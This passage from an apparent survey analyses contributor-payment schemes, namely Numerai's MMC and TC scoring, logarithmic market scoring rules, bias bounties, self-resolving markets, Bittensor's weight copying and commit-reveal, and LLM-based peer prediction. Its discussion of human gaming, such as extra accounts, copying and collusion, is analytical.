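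In April 2022, Numerai began paying for True Contribution (TC), which applies the same idea to the fund's returns. An optimizer turns the Meta Model into a portfolio and limits how much the portfolio depends on any one feature of the data. A forecaster who relied heavily on one feature could therefore earn well on CORR while hardly affecting the portfolio. Numerai's *True Contribution Details* explains that the company first tried leaving out each forecaster and rebuilding the portfolio. Forecasters with no stake always scored zero under this method, however good their predictions, and those with small stakes scored close to zero. The final version was a gradient,

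$$TC_i = \frac{\partial R}{\partial s_i},$$

where $R$ is the portfolio's return and $s_i$ is forecaster $i$'s stake. Numerai set a random half of the stakes to zero, calculated the gradient, and averaged the results of 100 such draws. This resembles the Banzhaf value, which also averages over random subsets of the other contributors, but it measures the effect of a small increase in stake instead of a whole submission.

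### Why Numerai replaced True Contribution

For rounds starting on or after 2 January 2024, Numerai paid 0.5 × CORR + 2 × MMC. It gave three reasons: MMC was more stable than TC, forecasters could calculate it themselves, and Numerai's own performance had been most stable when it paid for MMC. The last reason is weak evidence because market conditions also changed between the periods with different payment rules.

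Craib had earlier described TC as a black box tied to optimizer settings, which sometimes changed and differed between Numerai's two funds. Forecasters could also choose whether to stake on TC. Many large stakers had persistently negative TC but avoided losses by staking only on CORR. The average stake returned 30.65% in a year when the fund did poorly, so Craib wanted one compulsory rule.

He first proposed paying only for MMC. Participants objected that everyone would retrain their models to capture whatever the Meta Model had just missed, and that the Meta Model might then swing between a few directions. The final rule still paid for CORR, but at a lower weight.

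Numerai (2026) raised both weights that January, and its staking documentation gives two later changes.

| Rounds from | Payout score |
|---|---|
| 2 January 2024 | 0.5 × CORR + 2 × MMC |
| 1 January 2026 | 0.75 × CORR + 2.25 × MMC |
| 28 August 2026 | 3 × CORR + 15 × MMC |
| 6 November 2026 | 8 × NCORR + 32 × NMMC |

The jump in August partly reflects a change in staking. Forecasters used to risk the same money on many overlapping rounds at once, but now have to divide it between 64 rounds. NCORR and NMMC, defined in Numerai's *Scoring*, are versions of CORR and MMC that first remove the parts of a prediction explained by a set of known market exposures. The return on a stake is now

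$$\text{return} = \min\big(2,\ \max(-1,\ 8\,NCORR + 32\,NMMC)\big).$$

A forecaster who stakes 10 NMR and scores 0.01 on NCORR and 0.005 on NMMC gains 24%, or 2.4 NMR. If the scores were -0.01 and -0.005, the forecaster would lose 2.4 NMR. Scoring takes about 12 weeks, so the first of these rounds will finish in early 2027.

### Removing the Meta Model's part

Consider four stocks and a forecaster whose stake is too small to affect the Meta Model.

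| | Stock 1 | Stock 2 | Stock 3 | Stock 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submission $p$ | 1.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −1.4 |
| Meta Model $m$ | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Part explained by the Meta Model, $0.6m$ | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Remainder | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Target $t$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The submission's correlation with the Meta Model is 0.6, so Numerai subtracts 0.6 times the Meta Model. Multiplying the remainder by the target, stock by stock, and averaging the products gives an MMC of (0.4 + 0 + 0 + 0.4)/4 = 0.2. (Real scores are far smaller.)

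The forecaster could raise this score without learning anything new by submitting only the remainder. Numerai rescales every submission to the same standard deviation, so the remainder would be scaled up from 0.8 to 1, and MMC would rise from 0.2 to 0.25. But CORR would fall from about 1.00 to 0.71, and under the 2024 weights the total would fall from 0.90 to 0.85. In this example, the CORR payment is just enough to keep the forecaster from removing the consensus. If Numerai paid only for MMC, every forecaster would have a reason to remove the consensus, and the Meta Model could lose information that they all assumed others would supply.

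### Copies, extra accounts and large stakes

Suppose the other forecasters stake 90 NMR in total, and their average prediction is the Meta Model in the table above. As our forecaster stakes more on $p$, the Meta Model moves towards $p$, so less of $p$ is new.

| Forecaster's stake (NMR) | Share of all stakes | Meta Model's correlation with the target | Forecaster's MMC | Stake × MMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
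| 0 | 0% | 0.71 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.76 | 0.171 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 25% | 0.84 | 0.124 | 3.7 |
| 90 | 50% | 0.95 | 0.050 | 4.5 |
| 450 | 83% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

If the forecaster divides 90 NMR between three accounts and submits $p$ from each, the Meta Model doesn't change. Each account scores 0.05 and the total pay is still 4.5, so the manipulation gain is 1. Numerai therefore doesn't have to detect the copies. One participant in the discussion under Numerai's *What is Atomic Blockchain Staking?* suggested submitting the same predictions under several names as a convenient way to move money between models.

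Copying someone else's prediction still pays. If the forecaster stakes 10 NMR and a copier stakes 20 NMR on the same $p$, both score 0.124. The copier earns 2.5 NMR, while the forecaster's pay falls from 1.7 to 1.2 NMR. Numerai's main protection is that forecasters can't see one another's submissions.

In the last row of the table, a forecaster with 450 NMR makes the Meta Model perfect and earns nothing from MMC, because there is nothing left to add. Participants objected to this kind of outcome in *MMC staking starts Jan 2, 2024*. One called it unfair to the people who had built the Meta Model, and proposed removing each forecaster's own submission before calculating their score. Another suggested that past payouts had already bought the Meta Model, but the first participant replied that forecasters have to rebuild it every round.

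Numerai answered that most stakes are so small that removing them would make almost no difference, and that forecasters couldn't calculate such a score themselves because they don't have the other submissions. In the example, the first point holds for a forecaster with 1% of all stakes, whose score falls only from 0.200 to 0.197, but with 5% the score falls by 7%. For TC, Numerai compared the largest staker's gradients with and without their stake and found no significant difference, but acknowledged in *Question on TC* that there might be a difference for stakes above about 5%.

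These replies don't settle who should be paid for information already in the pool. Also, when stakes are large, what maximizes the forecaster's pay is no longer what's best for the Meta Model. In the example, pay peaks at a stake of about 70 NMR, although the Meta Model would keep improving up to a stake of 450.

In *MMC Calculation "Punishes" Originality During Meta-Model Burns*, other participants complained that unusual models score worse when the Meta Model does badly. This follows from the formula, in which MMC equals a submission's covariance with the target minus the product of its correlation with the Meta Model and the Meta Model's covariance with the target. If the Meta Model's covariance with the target is −0.02, two submissions with zero covariance of their own score 0.018 if they correlate 0.9 with the Meta Model, but only 0.006 if they correlate 0.3. They left out that the effect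 reverses when the Meta Model does well. If its covariance is +0.02, the same two submissions score −0.018 and −0.006, so the more unusual one scores higher.

This dependence also makes consistent forecasters' pay fluctuate, as a participant complained in *MMC2 Announcement*. At the time, forecasters could avoid this by choosing to be paid only for CORR, but they have not had that option since 2024.

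### Documented and feared gaming

The clearest documented case of gaming involved a bonus for accounts that ranked high on the leaderboard. A forecaster can submit a risky prediction from one account and its opposite from another. The accounts' ordinary gains and losses cancel, but one of them is likely to rank high and win the bonus. Numerai's *Leaderboard Bonus Exploit Uncovered* describes a version with three accounts, whose scores added up to zero in every round. Each account began with 40 NMR in October 2019. Less than six months later, they held 17, 38 and 167 NMR, which raised their total from 120 to 222.

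Numerai first announced that it would cancel the profits and ban the accounts. It later let the owner keep the money and the accounts, but made the accounts ineligible for the bonus, which it already planned to abolish. Numerai noted that the owner had never evened out the stakes. Once the stakes differed, gains and losses no longer cancelled out, so some of the profit may have come from ordinary payouts on the winning model.

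When a participant asked in *True Contribution Details* whether TC was open to the same attack, Numerai replied that opposite predictions received opposite scores and that the bonus was gone. The November 2026 caps bring back some asymmetry. If one person stakes 10 NMR on each of two opposite predictions from separate accounts, and their weighted scores are +1.5 and −1.5, the first account gains 15 NMR while the second can lose only 10. The person makes 5 NMR without knowing anything about the stocks. This requires extreme scores, such as 0.0375 on both NCORR and NMMC, and nobody has yet collected a payout under these caps.

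Numerai also scheduled a penalty for models whose predictions change a lot between rounds. Starting with the round of 14 November 2026, it would cut these models' gains but not their losses. A model with no history would keep only 0.025% of any gain. That discourages throwaway accounts, but a single earlier submission creates a history, and someone who owns two models with opposite predictions could keep both steady.

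Participants feared another attack that nobody is known to have carried out. Numerai used to scale down everyone's payouts when total stakes grew. In *A potential problem with MMC and payout_factor*, a 2021 discussion, a participant suggested that a forecaster could give predictions away so that newcomers would stake on them, payouts would fall, and skilled rivals would leave. In an informal poll, 17 of 31 people said they would withdraw most of their stake if payouts fell by half. Others thought the plan too costly and easy to notice. One recalled spotting many identical submissions, which came from new users running Numerai's example script. The new staking system no longer scales payouts down this way, so the attack would no longer work.

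The evidence on TC is less clear. A participant claimed in *TC isn't really True Contribution*, without offering data, that forecasters had earned high scores with noisy models that were deliberately unlike everyone else's. Another participant, who also offered no data, objected that noise is as likely to score below zero as above it, so its scores would average out over enough rounds.

### From stock returns to rationales

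A firm could apply Numerai's formula almost directly to numerical judgments. Reviewers' ratings of many answers would replace the stock predictions, and the average rating would replace the Meta Model. The firm can't subtract one written rationale from another, but it could give a rationale slightly more weight and measure how the judge changes. The influence functions described earlier do this for comparisons in a reward model's training data. This is harder when the rationales are in the judge's prompt, because the firm can only include a text or leave it out.

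Paying in proportion to stakes would remove the need to identify duplicate accounts, but reviewers would have to risk their own money. People with savings would gain more influence over the judge than people with expertise, and a reviewer with a correct but unpopular view might not dare to stake money on it.

The biggest difference is that Numerai can wait for market returns, which don't depend on what forecasters think of one another's predictions. Many judgments about AI systems have no such later check. A firm can't use the reviewers' consensus instead. If $t$ is proportional to $m$, everyone's MMC is zero, since the remainder is by construction uncorrelated with the consensus. Without an outside outcome, a payment system needs a different rule. The Bittensor network, for example, rewards evaluators for agreeing with one another.

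The formula could work for judgments that a firm can check later, such as whether a piece of code failed. Even then, the firm would have to decide which outcome to reward. Numerai can check predictions against market returns, but it has still replaced its payout target several times because a prediction could match the old target without helping the fund.

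## Paying each contributor for improving on the previous answer

A market scoring rule compares each forecast only with the one just before it, unlike Numerai, which compares each forecast with a pool that already contains everyone's submissions. The market has one public forecast, which anyone can change. Once the outcome is known, each person earns money if their change improved the forecast and loses money if it made the forecast worse.

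### One forecast that anyone can change

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment. Under the logarithmic rule, someone who gave probability $r$ to what actually happened scores $b \ln r$, where $b$ sets how much money is at stake. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, describes market scoring rules as scoring rules that people share in sequence. Anyone can use the rule if they agree to pay off the last person who used it. A person who changes the probability of the actual outcome from $r_{t-1}$ to $r_t$ therefore earns

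$$b \ln r_t - b \ln r_{t-1} = b \ln \frac{r_t}{r_{t-1}}.$$

Suppose $b = 1$ and the starting forecast is a 0.5 probability that a piece of code will fail. Reviewer A thinks the probability is 0.8 and changes the forecast to match. If the code fails, A earns ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. If it works, A has cut the probability of the actual outcome from 0.5 to 0.2 and loses 0.92, so the firm asks for a deposit of that amount first. A's expected profit is 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.19. Exaggerating to 0.9 would reduce it to 0.15. An honest forecast maximizes A's expected profit because A can't change the previous forecast, and the logarithmic rule gives honest forecasts the highest expected score.

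An ordinary betting market needs somebody to take the other side of each bet. Here the firm takes the other side, so the rule works even if only one specialist knows anything about the question.

### Extra accounts and copies

A could also move the forecast in two steps, using a different account for each.

| Change in the forecast | Profit if the code fails | Profit if it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.47 | −0.92 |
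| 0.5 to 0.65 | 0.26 | −0.36 |
| 0.65 to 0.8 | 0.21 | −0.56 |
| 0.8 repeated | 0 | 0 |

The two steps add up to the same profit or loss as the single one. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, shows that this holds for any number of steps, because the payments telescope:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} b \ln \frac{r_t}{r_{t-1}} = b \ln \frac{r_T}{r_0}.$$

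Every forecast between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once in the total payment, so it cancels. Splitting a change across several accounts therefore earns the same total as making it from one (a manipulation gain of exactly 1), and the firm doesn't need to know who owns which account. Someone who repeats A's forecast earns nothing. The firm's total bill doesn't depend on how many people take part. If the forecast starts at 0.5 and $b$ is 100 dollars, the firm can lose at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69 dollars.

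A market scoring rule keeps budget balance but gives up symmetry, as Asymmetric Data Shapley does when every submission forms its own group. Both therefore share the weakness that pay depends on the order of submissions. If a copier sees A's draft and changes the forecast to 0.8 before A does, the copier earns the whole 0.47 and A earns nothing.

### When people rush and when they wait

Since pay depends on order, people have to decide when to speak. *Informational Substitutes* shows that the decision depends on whether their pieces of information are substitutes or complements. For someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a cloudy sky are substitutes. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close.

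Two examples show how this affects profits. In the first, two reviewers each run an independent test that predicts with 80% accuracy whether the code will fail. In the second, the reviewers forecast whether a slogan breaks a 100-character limit. Reviewer A knows whether the slogan has more than 100 characters with its hashtags, and Reviewer B knows whether hashtags count. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and the slogan breaks the limit only if both are yes, so the forecast starts at 0.25.

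| | Expected profit for reporting first | Expected profit for reporting second |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests of the same code | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Two facts about the slogan | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The testers want to report first, while the reviewers of the slogan want to wait.

The paper proves general versions of both results for traders who take turns and can work out one another's information from honest forecasts. If their pieces of information are strong substitutes, the traders rush to reveal them in every equilibrium, whatever the order of turns. "Strong" means that a piece of information loses value even when others have revealed only part of theirs, or a blurred version of it. If the pieces are strong complements, traders wait as long as they can. The converses also hold. Without strong substitutes, for example, there is some order of turns in which rushing is not an equilibrium.

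In the proof of that converse, A takes a turn, then B, then A again. B has only one turn and so reports honestly, and A can then combine both pieces of information. The final forecast is the same whatever A does at first, so their expected profits always add up to the same total, and A gains whatever B loses. In the slogan example, A earns 0.22 by speaking first but 0.35 by staying silent until B has reported.

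This makes extra accounts valuable even when payments telescope. Suppose each account gets one turn and A's comes before B's. A second account with a turn after B's lets A wait, which raises A's expected profit by about 60%. A firm can't always solve the problem by choosing another scoring rule, since *Informational Substitutes* finds that no general method turns any given set of information into substitutes.

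The same reasoning applies to written answers. The paper discusses a question-and-answer forum in which each person posts once and the asker sets a random threshold. The prize goes to the person whose answer lifts the total value above the threshold. In the running example, A's and B's rationales improve a judge by 6 and 4 points separately and by 8 together. If the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 8, A wins with probability 6/8 by posting first and 4/8 by posting second. B's chances are 4/8 and 2/8, so both rush to post first. Both would wait if the rationales were complements, meaning that each added more when posted after the other.

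### Betting on changes to a model

*A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems* (Abernethy and Frongillo, 2011) applies telescoping payments to machine learning. It starts with the faults of the Netflix Prize, which offered a million dollars to the first team to make the company's film recommendations 10% more accurate. A 9.9% improvement would have earned nothing, and a 20% improvement would have earned no more than a 10% one. Teams also had good reason to hide their methods from one another.

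In their crowdsourced learning mechanism, the organizer publishes the current model and people bet on changes to it. When betting closes, the organizer reveals the test data $X$. If $L$ measures the model's errors, someone who changed model $w$ to $w'$ earns

$$L(w; X) - L(w'; X).$$

In total, the organizer pays the value of the last model's improvement over the first. If the last model is worse, the participants owe the organizer money. Paying the full value of every improvement would leave the organizer no better off, so Abernethy and Frongillo suggest paying a fraction of that value.

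A firm could treat an AI judge's written guidelines as the model and let people add, reword or delete them. If a guideline lowers the judge's accuracy by 3 points, its author would lose 3 points of pay and whoever deleted it would earn 3. The Shapley value has no direct way to reward a deletion. Applying the method to guidelines goes beyond the paper, whose worked examples are data compression and standard prediction tasks. According to *Informational Substitutes*, the results on rushing and waiting should carry over, although participants may find it harder to infer what others know from a change to a model than from a change to a probability.

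Participants have to deposit enough to cover their possible losses, which could put many reviewers off. Abernethy and Frongillo propose giving vouchers to the first people who join, so that they can bet without using their own money. But vouchers would make extra accounts profitable again, because someone with two vouchers could make money whether or not the event happened. They could move a forecast from 0.5 to 0.8 with one account and back to 0.5 with the other. If the event happened, the first account would win 0.47 and a voucher would cover the second account's loss. If it didn't, the second account would win 0.92 and a voucher would cover the first account's loss.

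### Bias bounties

Software companies offer bug bounties to outsiders who find flaws in their programs. A bias bounty similarly rewards people who find groups for whom a model works badly. Twitter held one in 2021, in which people judged written submissions. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, propose one in which an algorithm can judge submissions and repair the model.

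Each submission has two parts: a rule $g$ that picks out a group, and a model $h$ that works better for that group. Without $h$, people could claim bounties for problems nobody can fix, such as errors on blurry photographs. They also can't simply collect individual mistakes, because $g$ has to pick out cases they haven't seen.

The firm checks each submission on test data that it keeps hidden. If the group makes up a share $\mu$ of all cases and $h$ lowers the average error within it by $\Delta$, the overall error falls by $\mu\Delta$. The firm accepts the submission if

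$$\mu\Delta \geq \tfrac{3}{4}\varepsilon,$$

where the firm chooses $\varepsilon$ in advance. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the overall error has to fall by at least 1.5 percentage points. A model that cuts the error from 30% to 10% for a tenth of all cases passes, because it lowers the overall error by 2 points. The firm then uses $h$ for that group and the old model for everyone else. If this harms a group that an earlier submission had helped, the algorithm can send that group back to an earlier version of the model.

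With high probability, each accepted submission lowers the true error by at least $\varepsilon/2$. The error can't fall below zero, so the firm accepts at most $2/\varepsilon$ submissions, or 100 in this example. If the first model had an error of 28%, the limit would be 28.

Reusing the same test data is risky because every verdict reveals something about it, and people could learn to fit their submissions to it. The framework reveals only whether each submission passed. Since few can pass, there are relatively few possible sequences of verdicts, and the proof can cover them all. To handle $U$ submissions with a failure probability of $\delta$, it is enough to have

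$$n \geq \frac{65 \ln(2U/\delta)}{\varepsilon^3}$$

test cases. With $\delta$ at 5%, going from a thousand submissions to a million increases this number by only 65%. The cost of a small $\varepsilon$ is much higher. A million submissions require 1.1 million test cases at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 142 million at $\varepsilon = 0.02$. Globus-Harris and colleagues call the test set relatively small, which is fair in relation to the number of submissions it can handle, but few firms could collect that many human judgments. The formula is a worst-case guarantee, and the paper mentions refinements that would cut the second figure to about 20 million.

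### Fixed bounties and proportional pay

Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest paying in proportion to $\mu\Delta$, which lets the firm limit its total bill in advance. Splitting a submission then doesn't change the total payment, as long as every part passes the test. A fixed bounty for each accepted submission would reward splitting, as a trial at the University of Pennsylvania illustrates. In the trial, 36 teams of students tried to improve models that made predictions from US census data.

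One of the most successful teams submitted a better model for men and then another for women, which together cut the overall error from 28.0% to 17.0%. The team could have submitted the two as a single model with the same result, but a fixed bounty would have paid twice for the separate submissions. The team's next 13 accepted submissions lowered the error by only 0.3 points in total. Under a fixed bounty, those 13 would have earned 87% of the team's bounty money for less than 3% of its improvement. The students weren't necessarily splitting their work to game the trial, but their instructions encouraged them to get as many submissions accepted as they could.

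With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the firm would have rejected all 13. But someone with the first 11 points of improvement could still split them into up to seven parts of at least 1.5 points each and collect seven bounties. Under proportional pay, the threshold has the opposite effect, because two people who each find a 1-point improvement earn nothing separately, while someone who copies and combines their work is paid for 2 points. The firm chooses both the threshold and the test data, so it largely controls who gets paid. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) reports concerns that companies running their own bounties have a conflict of interest.

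Order also affects who gets paid. In one experiment, the researchers submitted models for the same 11 demographic groups in two different orders. The models for men and for women passed only in the first order, while those for Asian people, white people, middle-aged people and people of two or more races passed only in the second. The final overall error differed by 0.04 points between the two orders, but the error for Black people differed by 6.5 points.

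A rationale could fit this framework if $g$ picked out slogans with hashtags and $h$ was the judge with an added instruction to count them. The experiments used census records, so they don't show how often written instructions would pass.

### Questions whose answer nobody observes

The payments so far require an outcome or trusted test data. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use the last forecast in place of the outcome. People report one at a time, and each sees all the earlier forecasts. After every report, the market ends with probability $\alpha$. The last $k$ people receive a flat fee. Everyone else earns

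$$\sum_i r_i \ln \frac{q_{t,i}}{q_{t-1,i}},$$

where $q_{t,i}$ is the probability that person $t$ gives to answer $i$, and $r_i$ is the probability in the last forecast. Someone who moved the forecast from 0.5 to 0.8 earns 0.9 × 0.47 − 0.1 × 0.92 = 0.33 if the last forecast is 0.9, and loses 0.22 if it is 0.5.

A person's report can influence the forecast that determines their pay. Two confident forecasts that agree earn more than two uncertain ones, so people may be tempted to exaggerate in the hope that later reporters will believe them. The flat fee for the last $k$ people ensures that at least $k$ reports follow each person whose pay depends on their forecast. If those reports contain enough independent evidence, a lie will have little effect on the forecast that determines the liar's pay.

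The main theorem gives a value of $k$ at which honest reporting is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by lying at any stage if everyone else is honest. By the paper's formula, $k = 6$ is enough if each person has a yes-or-no signal that is right 80% of the time. The effects of small lies are harder to cancel out when evidence is more finely graded. For example, $k$ rises to 25 if each person's evidence has a 50% chance of strongly supporting the true answer, a 30% chance of weakly supporting it, a 15% chance of weakly opposing it and a 5% chance of strongly opposing it. If such a market lasts for 45 reports on average, each person has a 43% chance of receiving the flat fee, whatever they report.

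The theorem assumes that people are rational, indifferent to risk and start from the same beliefs. Different evidence must lead to different forecasts, and nobody's evidence can be negligible or overwhelming. Each person's evidence must also be independent of everyone else's, given the true answer. This condition would fail if many reviewers consulted the same chatbot, because its mistakes could affect the final forecast as well as the earlier ones. In some other equilibria, everyone repeats the same forecast and earns nothing, which is less than they expect to earn by being honest. Srinivasan and colleagues left empirical tests to future work.

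In the model, each person can report only once. Someone with several accounts could present one piece of evidence as several independent findings. With a signal that is right 80% of the time, one honest account moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.8 and earns 0.19 on average. Three accounts that each claim to have found such a signal move it to 0.985. If only one honest report followed and determined their pay, they would earn 0.59 on average. If six followed, they would earn 0.14, less than the one honest account. This protection works only if the six reports come from other people. A manipulator who also owns some of the last $k$ accounts can use them to support the earlier lie and still collect the flat fee.

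## Paying evaluators for agreeing with one another

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays people in its own token, TAO, for providing AI services and for judging them. It consists of subnets, each a market for one service, such as translation. Within a subnet, miners supply the service and validators score the miners. These scores often can't be checked against an outside outcome, so the network pays validators more when their scores match the consensus.

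### How Bittensor pays validators

Each validator locks up a stake of TAO and divides a total score of 1 among the miners. For each miner, the consensus is the median of the validators' scores, weighted by stake. The network cuts any higher score down to the consensus. Let $S_j$ be validator $j$'s stake, $w_j(i)$ its score for miner $i$, $\bar w(i)$ the consensus and $I(i)$ the miner's share of the miners' pay. Validator $j$'s share of the validators' pay in one round is

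$$D_j = \sum_i I(i)\, \frac{S_j \min\big(w_j(i), \bar w(i)\big)}{\sum_k S_k \min\big(w_k(i), \bar w(i)\big)}.$$

The network then averages this over rounds, giving most of the weight to the newest. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from the network's developers, sets out the formula and argues that a validator maximizes one round's pay by reporting the consensus. Scoring a miner above the consensus earns nothing extra and, because the scores must add up to 1, leaves less of the total to give the other miners.

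Suppose four validators have equal stakes. A, B and C judge miners X and Y honestly. D does no work, waits for the other three to publish their scores, and submits the median.

| Validator | Scores for X and Y | Scores after the cut | Share of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.4 | 23.7% |
| B | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 26.3% |
| C | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.5 | 23.7% |
| D (copier) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 26.3% |

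D earns 11% more than A or C and has no evaluation costs. B earns as much as D only because B's honest scores happen to match the median. According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, many large validators used D's strategy and earned higher returns than any single honest validator.

D gains nothing by dividing the same stake among several accounts, because Bittensor, like Numerai, pays in proportion to stake. But Bittensor gives its best score to someone who submits the consensus, while Numerai gives a contribution score of zero to someone who submits the Meta Model. Leave-one-out pay would also give D nothing, since the medians stay at 0.5 without D.

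Each approach can fail to reward useful feedback. Suppose four of five reviewers notice that a slogan is too long, and the fifth notices that it makes an illegal claim. Leave-one-out pay gives nothing to the first four, because the firm would still learn about the length without any one of them, while pay for agreement gives nothing to the fifth, because no one else reported the illegal claim.

### Hiding the scores

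Opentensor's remedy for copying is a commit-reveal scheme. Each validator submits a cryptographic fingerprint of its scores, then reveals the scores after a deadline. The fingerprint doesn't disclose the scores, but anyone can later check that the two match. The validator mixes a random number into the fingerprint because identical scores would otherwise produce identical fingerprints, which a copier could recognize. Once the scores are revealed, a copier can use them only in a later round.

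The paper proves that copying can lose money under this scheme. In the proof, the honest validators' scores switch at random between two patterns, so a validator who copies the last round's scores is wrong half the time. This shows only that copying loses money when scores change quickly enough and evaluation is cheap enough.

Opentensor ran a simulation with historical data from 30 subnets to find out how often real scores change that quickly. It gave each subnet an artificial validator that held 5% of the stake and always copied the latest visible consensus, then lengthened the hiding period. The table shows how long the hiding period had to be before the copier earned less per unit of stake than the median validator.

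| Shortest sufficient hiding period | Subnets |
|---|---|
| 1.2 hours | 5 |
| 3.6 to 10.8 hours | 9 |
| 13.2 to 22.8 hours | 6 |
| None found | 10 |

Even where hiding worked, copying remained worthwhile. A copier could instead lend its stake to an honest validator, who would keep 18% of the return as commission. Copying never returned less than the remaining 82%, so Opentensor expected copiers to stay. These figures also leave out the cost of evaluating miners. On five subnets, long hiding periods reduced the copier's return to about 95% of the median, so an honest validator earning the median would still do worse than the copier if it spent more than about 5% of its income on evaluation.

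Long hiding periods can also harm new miners. The network removes miners with low scores after a grace period, so a good newcomer could lose its place before its scores appear. Opentensor advises subnet owners who use long hiding periods to lengthen the grace period too.

A second working paper, Opentensor's *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024), proposes "liquid alpha", which adjusts how quickly a validator's pay responds to its newest scores, separately for each miner. In a simulation, a copier used scores that were five rounds old. When one miner's score jumped by 0.5, liquid alpha cut the copier's share of pay from 0.0071 to 0.0053, or by 25% (the paper gives 33%). When the jump was only 0.1, the cut was 6%, and from the eighth round on, liquid alpha helped the copier. On historical data, it shortened the time scores had to stay hidden on eight subnets, in two cases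 from 15 rounds to 7.

### Bittensor's rules in 2026

The first version of commit-reveal had a loophole. If a validator didn't reveal its new scores, the network kept using its old ones. A validator could wait for the others to reveal their scores, then choose whichever of its own two sets was closer to the consensus. Version 3, which Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0* dates to December 2024, encrypted scores for several rounds. Bittensor's guide *Commit Reveal*, updated in August 2026, says version 4 closed the loophole. The network now encrypts scores with a time lock that nobody, including the validator, can open early, and reveals them automatically.

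Subnet owners have to turn the feature on, and its default hiding period is one round, or about 1.2 hours. In the 2024 simulation, that was long enough on only 5 of the 30 subnets. Bittensor also concedes that if miners' rankings hardly change, old scores remain accurate enough to copy profitably and "nothing can prevent weight copying". Both of its guides nevertheless recommend a newer version of liquid alpha for subnets whose scores change about once a week. The release notes *Yuma Consensus v3 (available for all subnets)* also present this version as a way to discourage copying. Since the upgrade described in Bittensor's *The V446 Upgrade* (2026), subnet owners can choose whether liquid alpha uses the current round's consensus or the previous one's. None of these documents reports how common copying still is.

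Hiding scores doesn't stop validators from agreeing on them in advance. Suppose validators with 51% of the stake give miner X a score of 1 and miner Y a score of 0, while the other validators honestly give each 0.5. The consensus is then 1 for X and 0 for Y. X receives all of the miners' pay, and the colluders receive 68% of the validators' pay.

Such a coalition may need very few members. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, analysed data from 64 subnets up to February 2025 and found that, in more than half of them, fewer than 1% of accounts held 51% of the stake. Most accounts belong to miners, who don't need much stake, so the percentage makes control look more concentrated among validators than it is. Bittensor changed its staking system the day after the data ended. Lui and Sun also suggest discouraging copiers by basing more of validators' pay on how closely they match the consensus.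 Unless the scores are well hidden, this would encourage copying, because copiers match the consensus best.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction pays each person by how well their report predicts another person's report. Like the self-resolving markets described earlier, it needs no known right answer. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published the original version in 2005. It turns each report into a forecast of a randomly chosen peer's report and scores the forecast with the logarithmic rule.

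Suppose half of all slogans are good, and two reviewers each judge them correctly 80% of the time, making independent mistakes. They agree on 68% of slogans, so when one reports "good", the firm forecasts a 68% chance that the other will too. The firm pays each reviewer 1 dollar plus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the other's actual report. If the other reviewer is honest, a reviewer expects 37 cents for honesty and 10 cents for lying, so honesty is an equilibrium. But if both always report "good" without looking, each earns 61 cents. *Theorist Toolbox (2026)* notes that truth-telling is generally only one of many equilibria, and that uninformative ones can pay at least as well.

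Opentensor proposed a later version for services whose quality nobody can verify. Reviewers judge several items, and their score is how often they agree on the same item minus how often their reports agree across different items. In the example, honest reviewers score 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18, while reviewers who always report "good" score 1 − 1 = 0. But two reviewers who secretly share their answers agree on every slogan and score 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, so the firm still has to keep reports hidden.

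Yu (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, designed a similar payment for rankings, such as those people produce for RLHF. Each reviewer is paid according to how many pairs of items they put in the same order as one randomly chosen peer. Under a broad class of statistical models, a reviewer who ranks honestly is at least as likely to reach any given payment as one who lies. However, reviewers can rank answers honestly without explaining the order, so written reasons need another method.

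### Predicting one written review from another

A firm can estimate how often "good" follows "good", but it can't tabulate every possible pair of written explanations. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, use a language model instead. The model reads reviewer $i$'s text $x_i$ and estimates the probability of the peer's text $x_j$, one token at a time. The writer's gain is

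$$\text{gain}_i = \log P(x_j \mid x_i) - \log P(x_j).$$

The team's basic mechanism uses only the first term as the score, which gives the same incentives because the writer can't affect the second term. If reading A's remark about hashtags raises the estimated probability of B's explanation from 0.001 to 0.01, the gain is ln 10, or about 2.3.

A reviewer could earn some of this without effort by repeating obvious facts about the item. The second mechanism therefore shows the model a synopsis first, such as a paper's abstract. If the synopsis alone raises the probability to 0.005, A's remark adds only ln 2, or 0.69.

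Lu and colleagues prove that careful, honest reviewing is an approximate equilibrium. In their model, reviewers choose between no effort, low effort at cost $c_l$ and high effort at cost $c_h$. Let $I$ be the information that two careful reviews share, and $I_h$ the part of it that a low-effort review misses. If the firm pays

$$\alpha = \max\left(\frac{c_h - c_l}{I_h},\; \frac{c_h}{I}\right)$$

per unit of score, nobody can gain more than $\alpha\varepsilon$ by being lazy or dishonest, where $\varepsilon$ limits the language model's prediction error. For example, if high effort costs 12 dollars, low effort costs 2, $I = 1$ and $I_h = 0.5$, the firm has to pay 20 dollars per unit. With an error of 0.1, a reviewer could still gain up to 2 dollars by cheating.

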